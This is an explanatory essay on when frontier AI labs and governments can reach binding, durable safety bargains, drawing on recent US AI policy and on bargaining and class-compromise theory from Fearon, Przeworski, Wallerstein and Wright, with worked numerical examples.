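# When Can AI Developers and States Strike Lasting Safety Bargains?

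## What is a safety bargain between AI developers and states?

A safety bargain is an exchange in which companies that build highly capable AI models accept limits, disclosure or oversight, and a state gives them something they value in return. People in the field call these companies frontier labs because their models are among the most capable yet built. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In exchange, the state might offer relief from other laws, access to secret intelligence, or a promise that the rules will not change.

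Governments began pressing such companies for safety commitments in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, labs have signed pledges at summits and at the White House, agreed to let government scientists test models before release, and come under new statutes in California, New York and the European Union. Only some of these arrangements were exchanges, and the consequences for a company that fails to comply vary widely.

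### The parties

Frontier labs want to keep building and selling models with few surprises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that industry prefers flexible frameworks that let each company make its own decisions. Labs also ask for things only a state can supply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes policy submissions in which companies offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for regulatory relief. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to learn to assess powerful systems quickly and to share classified intelligence about threats.

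Labs fear both regulation and not knowing which regulation is coming. After a hands-off start, the Trump administration proposed a system for vetting models, and some in the industry then wished for a return to the Biden-era approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Labs also worry about lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

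Governments have to balance protecting citizens against promoting innovation at home and competing with other countries, and their priorities change. The Trump administration took office determined to remove obstacles to AI development, mainly because of the rivalry with China. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored having the government review the most capable models before release, and in June settled on voluntary review.

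A safety bargain can suit both a lab and a government and still be a poor one for the public, a third party that governments represent only in part. If a model causes serious harm, most of those who suffer will have had no say in the arrangement meant to prevent it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of how existing AI rules hold up, points out that officials and executives negotiated the 2023 White House commitments without public deliberation or legislative authority, and that the people affected cannot contest a lab's decision to deploy a model. Sometimes they cannot even read the terms. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains why the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court for information about the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. The framework was still unpublished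 in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, starting with which models it covers.

### What makes it a bargain

In *Working Class Power, Capitalist Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1999) defined a compromise between classes as a quid pro quo in which the members of each give up something of value, compared with a situation in which nobody makes concessions. His definition is also a useful standard for safety bargains. A lab that promises to run tests it would have run anyway has given up nothing, and neither has a government that agrees to drop a bill it never had the votes to pass. Wright also described the possibility of an illusory compromise, in which leaders announce benefits for everyone but the deal turns out to be a one-sided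 surrender.

By this test, a lab's one-sided pledge is not a safety bargain, because the state promises nothing in return. A law enacted over the industry's opposition is not one either, because the labs never agreed to it and receive nothing for it. An ordinary procurement contract is an exchange, but the state is paying for a product, and any safety terms are there to protect the buyer.

Congress has come close to proposing a safety bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would put AI firms under a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which is called federal preemption. Labs value preemption because it would give them one set of rules instead of many. In June, two House members,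 one from each party, had circulated a draft with three years of preemption, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). The complaint was about the terms, since someone can accept that a proposal is an exchange and still think the state gets too little in return.

By early December the terms on offer had changed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which would displace stronger state laws. One is from Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft. The bills look more like imposed laws than bargains, unless they include something else the labs want.

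### Binding and durable

A commitment is binding if breaking it carries a cost that the party in breach cannot waive. Such costs come in roughly three grades.

The weakest is reputation. A lab that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff or the trust of officials, and it cannot simply decide to undo those losses. But nobody sets their size in advance, and there may be none if nobody notices the breach. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on reputation, since the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

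A contract is stronger because the other party can sue or stop paying. But that party can also choose not to enforce it, and people outside the contract usually have no say. Under a statute, a regulator or a court can impose penalties, and the duties apply even to companies that never signed an agreement.

This ranking fits the lab's promises better than the state's. Suppose a legislature grants labs protection from certain lawsuits in return for outside audits. Courts can hold the labs to the audits, but the next legislature can repeal the protection, and in most cases no court will stop it. Because the state writes the law that is supposed to bind it, its promises are often harder to secure than the lab's.

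But companies have reason to cheat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that even a well-meaning company cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement, because shareholders will press it to cut corners. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides want today fails because one of them will later have reason to break it, and the other can foresee that.

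A bargain is durable if the parties still observe it after a change of government, company leadership, market position or technology. Being durable is different from being binding. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, had legal force but did not survive the change of administration in January 2025. Technology can also undo an arrangement. CSIS's analysts thought that Mythos had crossed a capability threshold that the existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate. A durable bargain does not have to be permanent. A three-year deal that both sides keep for its full term, through an election and a change of chief executive, is durable, while an open-ended deal that a lab drops when a rival overtakes it is not.

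### What each side gets without a deal

Without a bargain, developers and states often confront each other, each pursuing its aims by harming the other's interests. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways they can do this. Companies can move, or threaten to move, to places with weaker rules, and can lobby against regulation at home. States can fine companies, bring antitrust cases, restrict exports and limit access to energy or chips. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

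How hard a party should bargain depends on its outside option, which is what it can expect to get without a deal. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard treatment of this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states ever fight, when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing at the start on what the war would decide.

His example has two parties dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. If they do not, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The value of fighting is then, for either party,

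0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30.

So neither party should accept less than $30, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting. Such deals give each party between $30 and $70. That $40 range equals the total the two would have lost by fighting.

In general, suppose A's share of the stake can run from 0 to 1, A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A and B *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> respectively. Both prefer a deal to a fight when A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> wide and shifts up or down with *p*.

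Suppose A is a state, B is an AI lab, and the $100 represents everything at stake in how closely the state supervises the lab's releases. If a fight would cost the lab $40 instead of $20, the lab's outside option drops to $10, and the state can now get up to $90 from a bargain. A credible threat therefore improves the state's bargaining position even if the state never carries it out.

The result rests on three assumptions. One is that there is some true probability of winning, even if the parties estimate it differently. If they are overconfident, they can fail to see the range of deals that would leave both better off than fighting. If each is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Milder overconfidence also narrows the range. When each side puts its own chances at 70 percent, each demands $50, so only an even split is left. For example,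 a lab might expect its lobbyists to defeat any strict bill, while a legislator expects the next accident to get it passed.

Fearon also assumed that the parties are not risk-seeking. He thought this was plausible for most heads of state, but it may be less plausible for a company that believes the first to build a much more powerful system will take most of the market. His remaining assumption is that the parties can divide what they are arguing about. A lab can divide even a seemingly yes-or-no matter like a release by delaying it, restricting it to certain users or doing it in stages, and side payments can make up any remaining difference.

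Fearon argued that rational parties may fail to reach a deal even when a bargaining range exists. Each may have private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which at least one side can't credibly promise to keep the deal. He was writing about sovereign states, which have no court above them. Courts make a lab's promises to its government easier to enforce than a foreign power's, but it is still difficult to hold the government to its own promises.

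### Four invented cases

Suppose five labs publicly promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A minister hosts the signing but promises nothing in return. This is a pledge, and only concern for their reputations holds the labs to it. If the minister had privately agreed to shelve a licensing bill in exchange, this would be a safety bargain, though a weak one, because neither side could hold the other to it.

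Suppose a legislature requires outside audits, with heavy fines, after labs have spent a year lobbying against the bill. The fines make the duty binding, and it may well last, but it is the outcome of a confrontation the labs lost rather than a bargain. Real statutes tend to be harder to classify. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after considerable industry pushback, and a year later signed a much lighter one by the same senator. In New York, mandatory outside evaluation was dropped from the RAISE Act in the face of what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. Whether a softened law like these counts as a bargain depends on whether the labs agreed to the remaining duties or just failed to block them.

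In the third case, a defence ministry buys access to a model under a contract that requires the lab to guard the model against theft and let the ministry test each update. A court can enforce those terms, but they cover only what the ministry bought, so the contract is not a safety bargain. It would contain one if it also required the lab to let the ministry test every model before anyone could use it, because the ministry would then be paying for restraint towards the general public. That bargain would last as long as the ministry kept renewing the contract.

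In the last case, a statute imposes a broad duty to manage severe risks, and the regulator and the labs negotiate a detailed code. A lab that follows the code can count on the regulator to treat it as having met the duty, while a lab that departs from it faces closer inspection and possible fines. This is a binding safety bargain because the labs accept specific obligations in return for predictability, backed by statutory penalties. How long it lasts depends on who can rewrite the code, and how quickly, once the models change. The closest real parallel is the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

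### Why a theory about workers and capitalists is relevant

Social scientists have studied the settlement between labour and capital in rich democracies more closely than most long-running bargains between antagonists. *The Structure of Class Conflict in Democratic Capitalist Societies* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1982) models a class compromise in which workers consent to private profit and capitalists consent to democratic institutions through which workers can press their claims.

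As in that relationship, AI developers and states have conflicting interests, but each depends on something the other controls. Wright held that capitalists would generally prefer workers who were not organised at all, and a lab might likewise prefer a state with no power to stop a release. Monthly Review's *An Exchange*, a debate about power and the welfare state, describes mutual dependence in older relationships, where landowners and farm workers need each other and modern governing elites need at least the acquiescence of voters. Labs own the models and know most about what they can do. States control legal permission, export licences and, in many places, access to the power grid. Singh and Reuel mainly criticise earlier writing on the subject for treating the relationship as a pure struggle, when each side can also add to the other's power.

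Applying the wage bargain to AI is an inference, since Przeworski, Wallerstein and Wright were writing about classes and none of their evidence concerns software companies. The most natural mapping puts the labs in the capitalists' position, because they own the assets and decide on investment. The state, acting for the public, is in the workers' position, because it tolerates private profit and continued development and asks for restraint in return. The analogy is imperfect. Unlike workers, a state can legislate. Union members generally know what their leaders have signed, but the public generally does not know what is in the White House framework. Wages are also easy to count, whereas labs and governments have no agreed measure of how much safety a given limit provides.

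## How does the theory of class compromise explain lasting deals?

Marx expected workers to learn that they could secure their material interests only by abolishing capitalism. Most workers in the rich democracies settled for higher wages instead. Przeworski (1980), in *Material Interests, Class Compromise, and the Transition to Socialism*, asked whether settling was rational for people who cared only about their material welfare. He favored the case for revolution by assuming that a socialist economy would meet material needs at least as well as a capitalist one. If workers still had reason to settle, the explanation could not be that socialism performs badly.

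At any given moment, capitalists and workers divide a fixed product into profits and wages, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Marx thought this remained true even as the economy grew. Defenders of capitalism replied that growth lets both sides gain, but Przeworski found a gap in their argument too, because capitalists could invest part of their profits and keep everything the investment yields. The economy would then grow without workers getting any of the gains. Growth makes a deal possible, but workers still need some reason to believe that they will share in the gains.

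### What each side has to promise

In a capitalist economy, most investment comes from profits. If workers took all the profit, the machinery would wear out, and production and employment would fall. So workers need capitalists to make profits, but profits alone do not guarantee workers anything. Capitalists can spend the money on themselves, hoard it or send it abroad. Even if they invest it well, they can keep the proceeds or share them with some other group whose support they want. Their market relationship with the workers ends once they have paid wages.

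Workers have reason to tolerate profit only if they can treat it as investment made on their behalf. In Przeworski's account, capitalists must commit to turning some share of profit into higher wages and investing some share of it. In return, workers keep their demands low enough to leave a profit.

Labour movements did ask for both commitments. In 1975 a leader of the Italian Communist Party told its central committee that holding back wage claims would not automatically produce more investment. The party wanted control over investment in exchange for austerity. In 1973 Irish trade unions had asked for a guarantee that wage restraint would lead to productive investment rather than larger incomes for the privileged.

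By analogy, if a state lets AI labs keep developing in the hope of safer systems later, it needs to know that the labs will spend some of their growing revenue on safeguards, and that those safeguards will protect the public and not only the labs' customers.

### The arithmetic of restraint

The model has three quantities in each period *t*: output *Y*, which consists of wages *W* and profit *P*. Capitalists save and invest a share *s* of their profit. An extra unit of output takes *c* units of capital to produce, so investing *sP* raises the next period's output by *sP*/*c*. Workers save nothing. Output then grows like this:

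*Y*<sub>t+1</sub> = *W*<sub>t</sub> + (1 + *s*/*c*) *P*<sub>t</sub>

Workers demand a share *r* of current profit as an immediate wage increase. Przeworski treats *r* as a measure of their militancy:

*W*<sub>t+1</sub> = *W*<sub>t</sub> + *rP*<sub>t</sub>

Profit is whatever output remains after wages, so subtracting the second equation from the first gives

*P*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 + *s*/*c* − *r*) *P*<sub>t</sub>.

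A compromise requires *r* to lie between 0 and 1 + *s*/*c*. At 0, workers get nothing from current profits and have no reason to consent. The upper limit is above 1 because capitalists earn a return on their investment before they pay the wage increase. At that limit, wages absorb all of the next period's profit, but capitalists still own their factories.

The equation also implies that some settlements within these limits cannot keep delivering wage increases. Profit grows only if *r* is less than *s*/*c*. When *r* is larger, each round of wage increases leaves less profit to pay for the next, and wages approach a ceiling.

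Suppose profit starts at 100, *c* is 3, and capitalists invest 60 percent of profit, so *s* is 0.6. Then *s*/*c* is 0.2, and before any wage increase profit would grow by a fifth each period. The table compares a modest demand, a large demand and outright confiscation. Its middle columns show how far yearly wages have risen above their starting level.

| Workers' demand and capitalists' response | After 10 periods | After 20 periods | Value at discount factor 0.8 | Value at discount factor 0.9 |
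|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1, investment continues | 159 | 573 | 333 | 9,000 |
| *r* = 0.4, investment continues | 179 | 198 | 444 | 1,286 |
| *r* = 0.4, investment stops | 99 | 100 | 308 | 783 |
| *r* = 1, investment stops | 100 | 100 | 400 | 900 |

Workers who look ten periods ahead do better with the large demand, if capitalists keep investing. By the eleventh period the modest demand has produced the higher yearly wage, and after twenty it has raised wages almost three times as much. In total extra pay, however, the large demand stays ahead until the seventeenth period. Given the same numbers, an official who expects to serve four years and a union that expects to exist for forty could reasonably choose differently.

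The last two columns add up all future increases in yearly pay, giving less weight to later ones. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next period compared with this one. At 0.8, a wage increase due next year is worth 80 percent of the same increase now. Przeworski has workers discount the future according to risk, so a low factor need not mean that they are impatient. They may just doubt that capitalists will keep the deal. If the discount factor is *δ* and *g* stands for 1 + *s*/*c* − *r*, the discounted value is

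*rP*<sub>0</sub> × *δ* / [(1 − *δ*)(1 − *δg*)],

as long as *δg* is less than 1. The 9,000 in the table should not be taken literally, since it assumes that profits grow by a tenth every period for ever.

If investment stays the same whatever workers demand, a unit of profit left with capitalists becomes 1 + *s*/*c* units a period later. Workers then gain by waiting if *δ*(1 + *s*/*c*) is more than 1, which in this example means a discount factor above 0.83. Below that, they do best to take as much as they can immediately.

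But investment does not usually stay the same. At a discount factor of 0.8, the large demand is worth 444 to workers if capitalists keep investing and 308 if they stop, while the modest demand is worth 333. A believable threat to stop investing therefore makes workers prefer the modest demand to the large one, but confiscation is still their best choice because it is worth 400 even with no further investment. At a discount factor of 0.9, the modest demand is worth much more than any other option.

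### Why distrust leads to larger demands

Przeworski and Wallerstein worked out what happens when each side chooses its best reply to the other. If there is a high risk that capitalists will fail to deliver the promised wages, workers' welfare peaks both at a low level of militancy, with *r* at about 10 percent of current profit, and at full confiscation. In between, workers ask for enough to deter investment but not enough to make up for losing it.

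Workers' best strategy then depends on how militant they already are. Those who are not very militant do better by moderating their demands in return for more investment. They might do better still if they could jump to very high militancy, but mobilising people takes time, organisation and money. Capitalists know this, so a threat to jump is not very persuasive. Workers who have already passed a certain threshold of militancy do best by increasing it until they claim the means of production themselves.

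If workers can be fairly sure that a deal will hold, they do best at a single point, where militancy is low and investment is high. They are much better off there than they could be by becoming more militant when the risk is high. So in this theory, workers are moderate because they are confident that capitalists will keep their side of the deal, and they need not like capitalists or think the distribution of income fair.

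If the same logic applies to AI, a government that expects labs to break their promises should press for the strictest limits it can impose now. It might do so even if it would prefer moderate limits it could count on. Labs that want moderate limits would then have a reason to make their own promises enforceable. This is an inference, and it assumes that a government can think about the long run the way the model's workers do.

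### Where certainty comes from

Przeworski and Wallerstein named three sources of risk. One is a lack of cohesion. If a union cannot speak for all workers, firms outside the agreement may pay lower wages and undercut those that signed it. Another is the state, because a deal is worth less if the government will not enforce it or will enforce only one side's claims. The last is ordinary economic risk, such as a recession or a shock from abroad, which can make a promise impossible to keep even for people who meant to keep it.

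Depending on how certain each class is, there are four outcomes:

- If both are very uncertain, workers become highly militant and capitalists disinvest whatever the workers do.
- If only the capitalists are fairly certain, a compromise is possible because workers fear that higher demands would drive investment away.
- If only the workers are fairly certain, a compromise is possible because capitalists fear that workers will become militant if they stop investing.
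- If both are fairly certain, either of these compromises can form.

Threats are therefore part of the compromise. Each class cooperates partly because it can see what the other would do if cooperation ended.

Institutions can reduce the risk. Przeworski pointed to corporatism, a system in which the state and a few national organisations of labour and business negotiate economic policy, as in Sweden. Such organisations can commit their members for longer than one wage round or one electoral term. He also held that wider voting rights, public funding of election campaigns and the regulation of prices and profits made the distribution of income more predictable.

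Even small departures from the usual terms can cause alarm in a settled system. In 1971 a German tax commission proposed raising the top rate of income tax from 53 to 58 percent, and party delegates voted for 60. The economics minister, Karl Schiller, told cabinet colleagues that these people were evidently trying to set up a different sort of republic.

In Przeworski and Wallerstein's theory, the state coordinates and enforces an agreement between two classes. In a safety bargain, the state is also one of the parties, so its promises are hard to secure. A cohesive legislature and a long record of keeping promises might reduce the risk that the state breaks its word, but neither replaces a separate enforcer.

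### The valley of transition

The figures for confiscation assumed that the factories kept running and that capitalists replaced worn-out equipment. Przeworski thought this unrealistic, because owners who expect no profit do better by letting their equipment run down and moving whatever they can abroad.

An economic crisis may also start before a socialist government takes office. The Polish economist Oskar Lange recommended that such a government nationalise much of industry all at once to avoid a crisis. But he saw that panic would begin before the election, when the government could not yet nationalise anything. On the eve of the Italian election of 1976, an industrialist said that he and his peers should have stayed and fought, but that their money was already in Switzerland.

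New owners would also have to learn how to run the economy. Nationalising industries, distributing land and centralising credit all require administrative skills that take time to learn. Przeworski therefore expected workers' living standards to fall at first, even if they later rose above what capitalism could have offered. He called this the valley of transition.

In a simple example, yearly income would stay at 100 under the existing system. A transition cuts it to 70 for five years and then raises it to 120 permanently. Workers lose 150 over the first five years and gain 20 a year afterwards, so they do not break even until halfway through the thirteenth year, even without discounting future income. A democratic government would face several elections before then. Przeworski concluded that workers with democratic rights would not begin the transition for material gain, or would abandon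 it before it was complete.

The valley deters people only if they are better off now than they would be at its lowest point, so it does not deter workers whose living standards have already fallen that far.

A state that stopped frontier AI development might also face a valley, with investment leaving and rivals catching up before the public saw any benefit. That prospect could make it settle for less than it wanted. But the same condition applies here. If citizens believed that continued development was likely to end in catastrophe, these losses would deter them much less. Both points are inferences from a theory about income, which can recover after a fall, whereas a society might not recover from a catastrophe.

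### Why both sides can lose without a commitment

The economist Kelvin Lancaster had already shown in *The Dynamic Inefficiency of Capitalism* (1973) that a lack of commitments can leave an economy worse off. In his game, workers decide how much of output to consume, and capitalists divide the rest between investment and their own consumption. *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution* (Başar, Haurie and Ricci, 1985) describes the outcome as inefficient compared with the social optimum. If workers consume less, capitalists may not invest what is left, and if capitalists do invest, workers may not leave them the returns.

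In the two-period version of the game that Başar and colleagues analysed, capitalists give up one unit of consumption to create one unit of capital. They consider only what the capital will be worth to them, not what it will be worth to workers. Suppose it is worth 0.7 to each side, or 1.4 in total. That is more than the one unit of consumption given up, so both sides could gain if workers gave up part of that unit. But capitalists acting alone would give up 1 to get 0.7, so they invest nothing.

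One way out is for capitalists to move first. Başar and colleagues added a cost of bargaining to the game, such as output lost to strikes, and let capitalists announce their investment at the start of each period, before workers made their claims. Workers who knew the investment was coming demanded less, and both sides did better than when they chose without knowing the other's decision. Letting workers go first made no difference.

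The two sides do not always settle who moves first. In 1983, the Finnish economist Matti Pohjola studied a version of the original game in which one side announces all its future actions in advance. Both sides gained whichever of them led, but neither wanted to lead, so the game ended in stalemate. By analogy, labs might get milder rules by committing to safety spending before a legislature acts. But labs and the legislature might each prefer to wait for the other, even though both would gain if either went first.

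Repetition can also sustain cooperation. In *Efficient equilibria in a differential game of capitalism*, Haurie and Pohjola (1987) gave Lancaster's game an infinite horizon and had the parties agree on an efficient plan, meaning that neither side could do better without hurting the other. If either departed from the plan, both would return to the uncooperative behaviour of the original game. This threat can be enough to sustain the plan, and it is credible because fighting is each side's best response once the other is fighting. Haurie and Pohjola thought the result substantially revised the view that capitalism is inherently inefficient.

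A simplified version shows how much the future has to matter. Suppose a party gets 10 in each period of a deal, 16 in the period when it cheats, and 4 in every period of conflict after that. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

10 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 16 + 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which holds if *δ* is at least 0.5. If cheating brought in 28 instead of 16, the party would need a discount factor of at least 0.75. So a deal that was once stable can fail because a new technology or a market opening has made a single breach more profitable, even though neither party has become less patient.

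The threat of conflict also gives a party little reason to keep the deal if conflict would be nearly as good for that party. Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, the parties may not reach it, because permanent conflict is an equilibrium of the same game. Two parties that expect permanent conflict may remain in it.

Kaitala and Pohjola's *Economic Growth and Income Redistribution* makes the game more like the relationship between a government and an industry. In their version, workers hold political power and redistribute income through taxes, while capitalists control accumulation. Each side remembers what the other has done, so threats can again support cooperation. In the efficient equilibria, income flows from rich to poor in the long run. The side with political power therefore seems able to claim a lot without ruining the investment it depends on, provided it too has a reason to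 stop at the agreed amount.

### Risk and class as fixed facts

Przeworski and Wallerstein acknowledged that they took the levels of risk and the discount rates as given. This is a serious limitation because much of the theory's explanation depends on these two factors. Workers and employers helped to build the institutions that made their promises reliable, often after long conflicts, so some of what the model treats as a cause of compromise is the result of earlier compromises. The theory can explain why a deal lasts where people trust the arrangements behind it, but it explains much less well how two hostile parties come to trust them.

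The limitation also suggests that the parties could bargain over certainty, for example by paying for an arbitrator or giving up the right to change certain terms. A side that values certainty enough might accept a smaller share in return. The theory gives good reason to expect such trades but does not explain what each side would have to give up to make them.

The model also treats each class as a single actor. In an essay in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986), the philosopher Jon Elster questioned whether classes are the main groups that act together in politics. People also organise around religion, language, race and nationality, and these groups often include people from different classes. For example, workers and capitalists in a country's outlying regions may unite against those at its centre.

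The assumption is no more realistic for capitalists. In the model, they choose one rate of investment with their combined consumption in mind, but in practice each firm decides for itself. A firm may want all the others to keep investing so that workers stay moderate, while it moves its own money abroad. Przeworski and Wallerstein partly meet this objection by including cohesion among the sources of risk, so that a compromise can fail when either side cannot control its members. But they do not explain why a union or an employers' association would hold together in the first place. The problem is likely to be worse among AI labs, which compete to be first as well as for profits.

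In the equations, militancy only takes income away from profit. Wright later amended this by arguing that organised workers can also help employers solve problems.

### How well the evidence fits

The theory is difficult to test directly because it concerns choices that people did not make. Przeworski and Wallerstein later argued that comparing past governments cannot show the limits on what governments could have done. Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2020) replied in *Class, Power, and the Structural Dependence Thesis* that this argument, taken literally, would make the theory impossible to test empirically. They looked instead for the effects that the theory predicts on British incomes between 1892 and 2018.

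They were testing a stronger claim that Przeworski and others had built on the same reasoning, namely that capitalists' control of investment leaves almost no room to shift income towards labour. If so, gains by workers should soon undo themselves. High employment gives workers more bargaining power and raises the wage share, the part of national income that goes to employees. Profits then fall, investment and employment follow, and workers lose that bargaining power. The wage share should therefore fluctuate around a nearly constant level.

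Fiorio and colleagues found some evidence of this cycle in the short run. Over longer periods, however, the wage share moved much more than the claim allows, and the relative power of the two classes was among the main causes. In an earlier version of the study, covering 1950 to 2010, they measured that power by the share of workers in unions and by how easily capital could move. Evidence from Britain alone can't settle the matter, and its bargaining institutions have never been as centralised as Sweden's. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that investment keeps the terms of a settlement within a narrow range.

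They are easier to reconcile with the basic model, in which any *r* between 0 and 1 + *s*/*c* can form part of a compromise. An essay in the socialist journal Catalyst (2025) distinguishes the claim that capitalism sets some limits on how far either share can rise or fall, which is hard to dispute, from the claim that those limits doom every attempt to give labour a larger share. The British figures suggest that the second claim is false.

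Przeworski and Wallerstein's theory has also been tested across countries. In *Class Compromises in Industrial Democracies*, Masters and Robertson (1988) examined 20 advanced industrial democracies between 1965 and 1983, when growth slowed in most of them. They argued that when the economy provides less for the two classes to share, the state uses economic policy to add to it and becomes a third member of the coalition, a more active role than enforcer. The study tests only one part of the theory, because what governments do when growth weakens cannot show whether workers who distrust their employers really have two peaks to choose between.

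## Can a stronger counterpart leave business better off?

Wright argued that organised workers can help employers solve problems. If so, capitalists may gain from a stronger labour movement. He expected a compromise to last longer where workers gave that help.

Besides the illusory compromise, Wright described two real kinds. In a negative class compromise, the two sides are like armies that can hurt each other but can't win, so they trade real concessions for a truce. Wright put Przeworski's bargain close to this kind because the workers' main contribution is to hold back. In a positive class compromise, the two sides actively cooperate and both end up with more than they could get by fighting.

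### The reverse-J curve

Wright's argument is about associational power, which workers get from collective organisations such as unions, parties and works councils (bodies that represent employees inside a firm). Structural power comes from workers' position in the economy. A crane operator in a busy port has structural power even without belonging to a union, because one person's absence can hold up a ship. By analogy, a state has structural power over AI labs if their data centres or many of their customers are on its territory. Its equivalent of associational power comes from regulators with trained staff, statutes, courts and agreements with other states. A state may have a lot of structural power but very little associational power.

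Wright drew a graph with workers' associational power along the bottom and capitalists' interests up the side. The line starts high on the left, where workers are unorganised and compete for jobs. It falls as they organise, because employers lose some of their freedom to set wages and dismiss people. Past a threshold it rises again, but never to its starting height. Wright called this shape a reverse J. He admitted in his 1999 draft that neither axis has natural units, so the steepness of each side is arbitrary and the curve cannot be used to work out how much organisation is enough.

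### Five games between workers and capitalists

To explain why the line turns upward, Wright reduced class conflict to a choice each class makes between cooperating with the other and opposing it. Cooperative workers work hard and do not campaign against their employers. Cooperative capitalists pay as much as the firm can afford, accept unions and invest in ways that create jobs.

The table uses invented numbers that match Wright's rankings. In every game, if one side cooperates and the other opposes, the side that opposes gets 5 and the side that cooperates gets 0. Each pair lists the workers' payoff first.

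| Game | Both oppose | Both cooperate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalist domination | −1, 4 | 0.5, 3 | Workers give in: 0, 5 |
| Pure conflict | 1, 1 | 0.5, 3 | Both fight: 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Both fight if they meet once, but may cooperate if they keep meeting |
| Assurance | 1, 1 | 6, 6 | Both cooperate if each trusts the other to |
| Worker domination | 4, −1 | 3, 0.5 | Capitalists give in: 5, 0 |

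Under capitalist domination, employers can punish protest with little loss to themselves. Workers get a payoff of −1 if they fight and 0 if they keep quiet, so they keep quiet and the capitalists get 5.

As workers organise, their strikes make open conflict worse for capitalists. Conflict then becomes worthwhile for workers, which turns the game into pure conflict. Workers now prefer fighting to mutual cooperation because cooperative capitalists treat them only slightly better than hostile ones do, and a union that stops fighting loses its ability to mobilise. Each side does better by opposing the other, whatever the other does, so the most they can hope for is a truce.

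More organisation raises workers' payoff from mutual cooperation, here from 0.5 to 3. Both sides now prefer cooperation to conflict, but each would do better still by cheating while the other cooperates. In this prisoner's dilemma, the two sides fight if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can stop both from cheating.

Greater worker power can then make cooperation more productive for capitalists too, which moves the payoffs towards an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does and only mistrust prevents it. Wright doubted that capitalism ever fully reaches this point, because employers would prefer their workers' full cooperation without concessions to any deal. In the last game, workers are strong enough to make capitalists cooperate without conceding anything in return, and can even direct investment.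 Wright associated this with democratic socialism.

The capitalists' results follow the curve. They get 5 when they dominate, 1 in pure conflict, 3 in the prisoner's dilemma if cooperation holds, and 0 when workers dominate, so the line falls again at the far right of Wright's extended graph.

### How patient the parties must be

Let *T* be the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff from mutual conflict. With a discount factor of *δ* and Haurie and Pohjola's threat of permanent conflict, keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

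*R* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*(*T* − *P*), so the condition is

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the discount factor must be at least 0.5.

A stronger counterpart can lower that threshold. If its help raises the value of cooperation from 3 to 4, a discount factor of a quarter is enough. If it can fine a cheat 1, *T* falls to 4 and the threshold falls to a third. A fine of 2 removes the temptation to cheat. A counterpart too weak to do much damage raises the threshold. If open conflict is still worth 2 to the other party, that party needs a discount factor of two thirds.

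*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) proves that the same condition applies to any number of players who can see each other's actions, provided that the worst punishment available is a return to general conflict. The condition has to hold for every player, and it is harder to meet if cheating takes time to discover. So five labs might all want a mutual slowdown and still be unable to sustain it because one lab is short of money and cares too little about next year.

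Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation either. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas in laboratories. In their fifteenth game, 53 percent of players opened by cooperating when the condition held, against 17 percent when it did not. The difference was smaller in their first game, at 51 percent against 34 percent.

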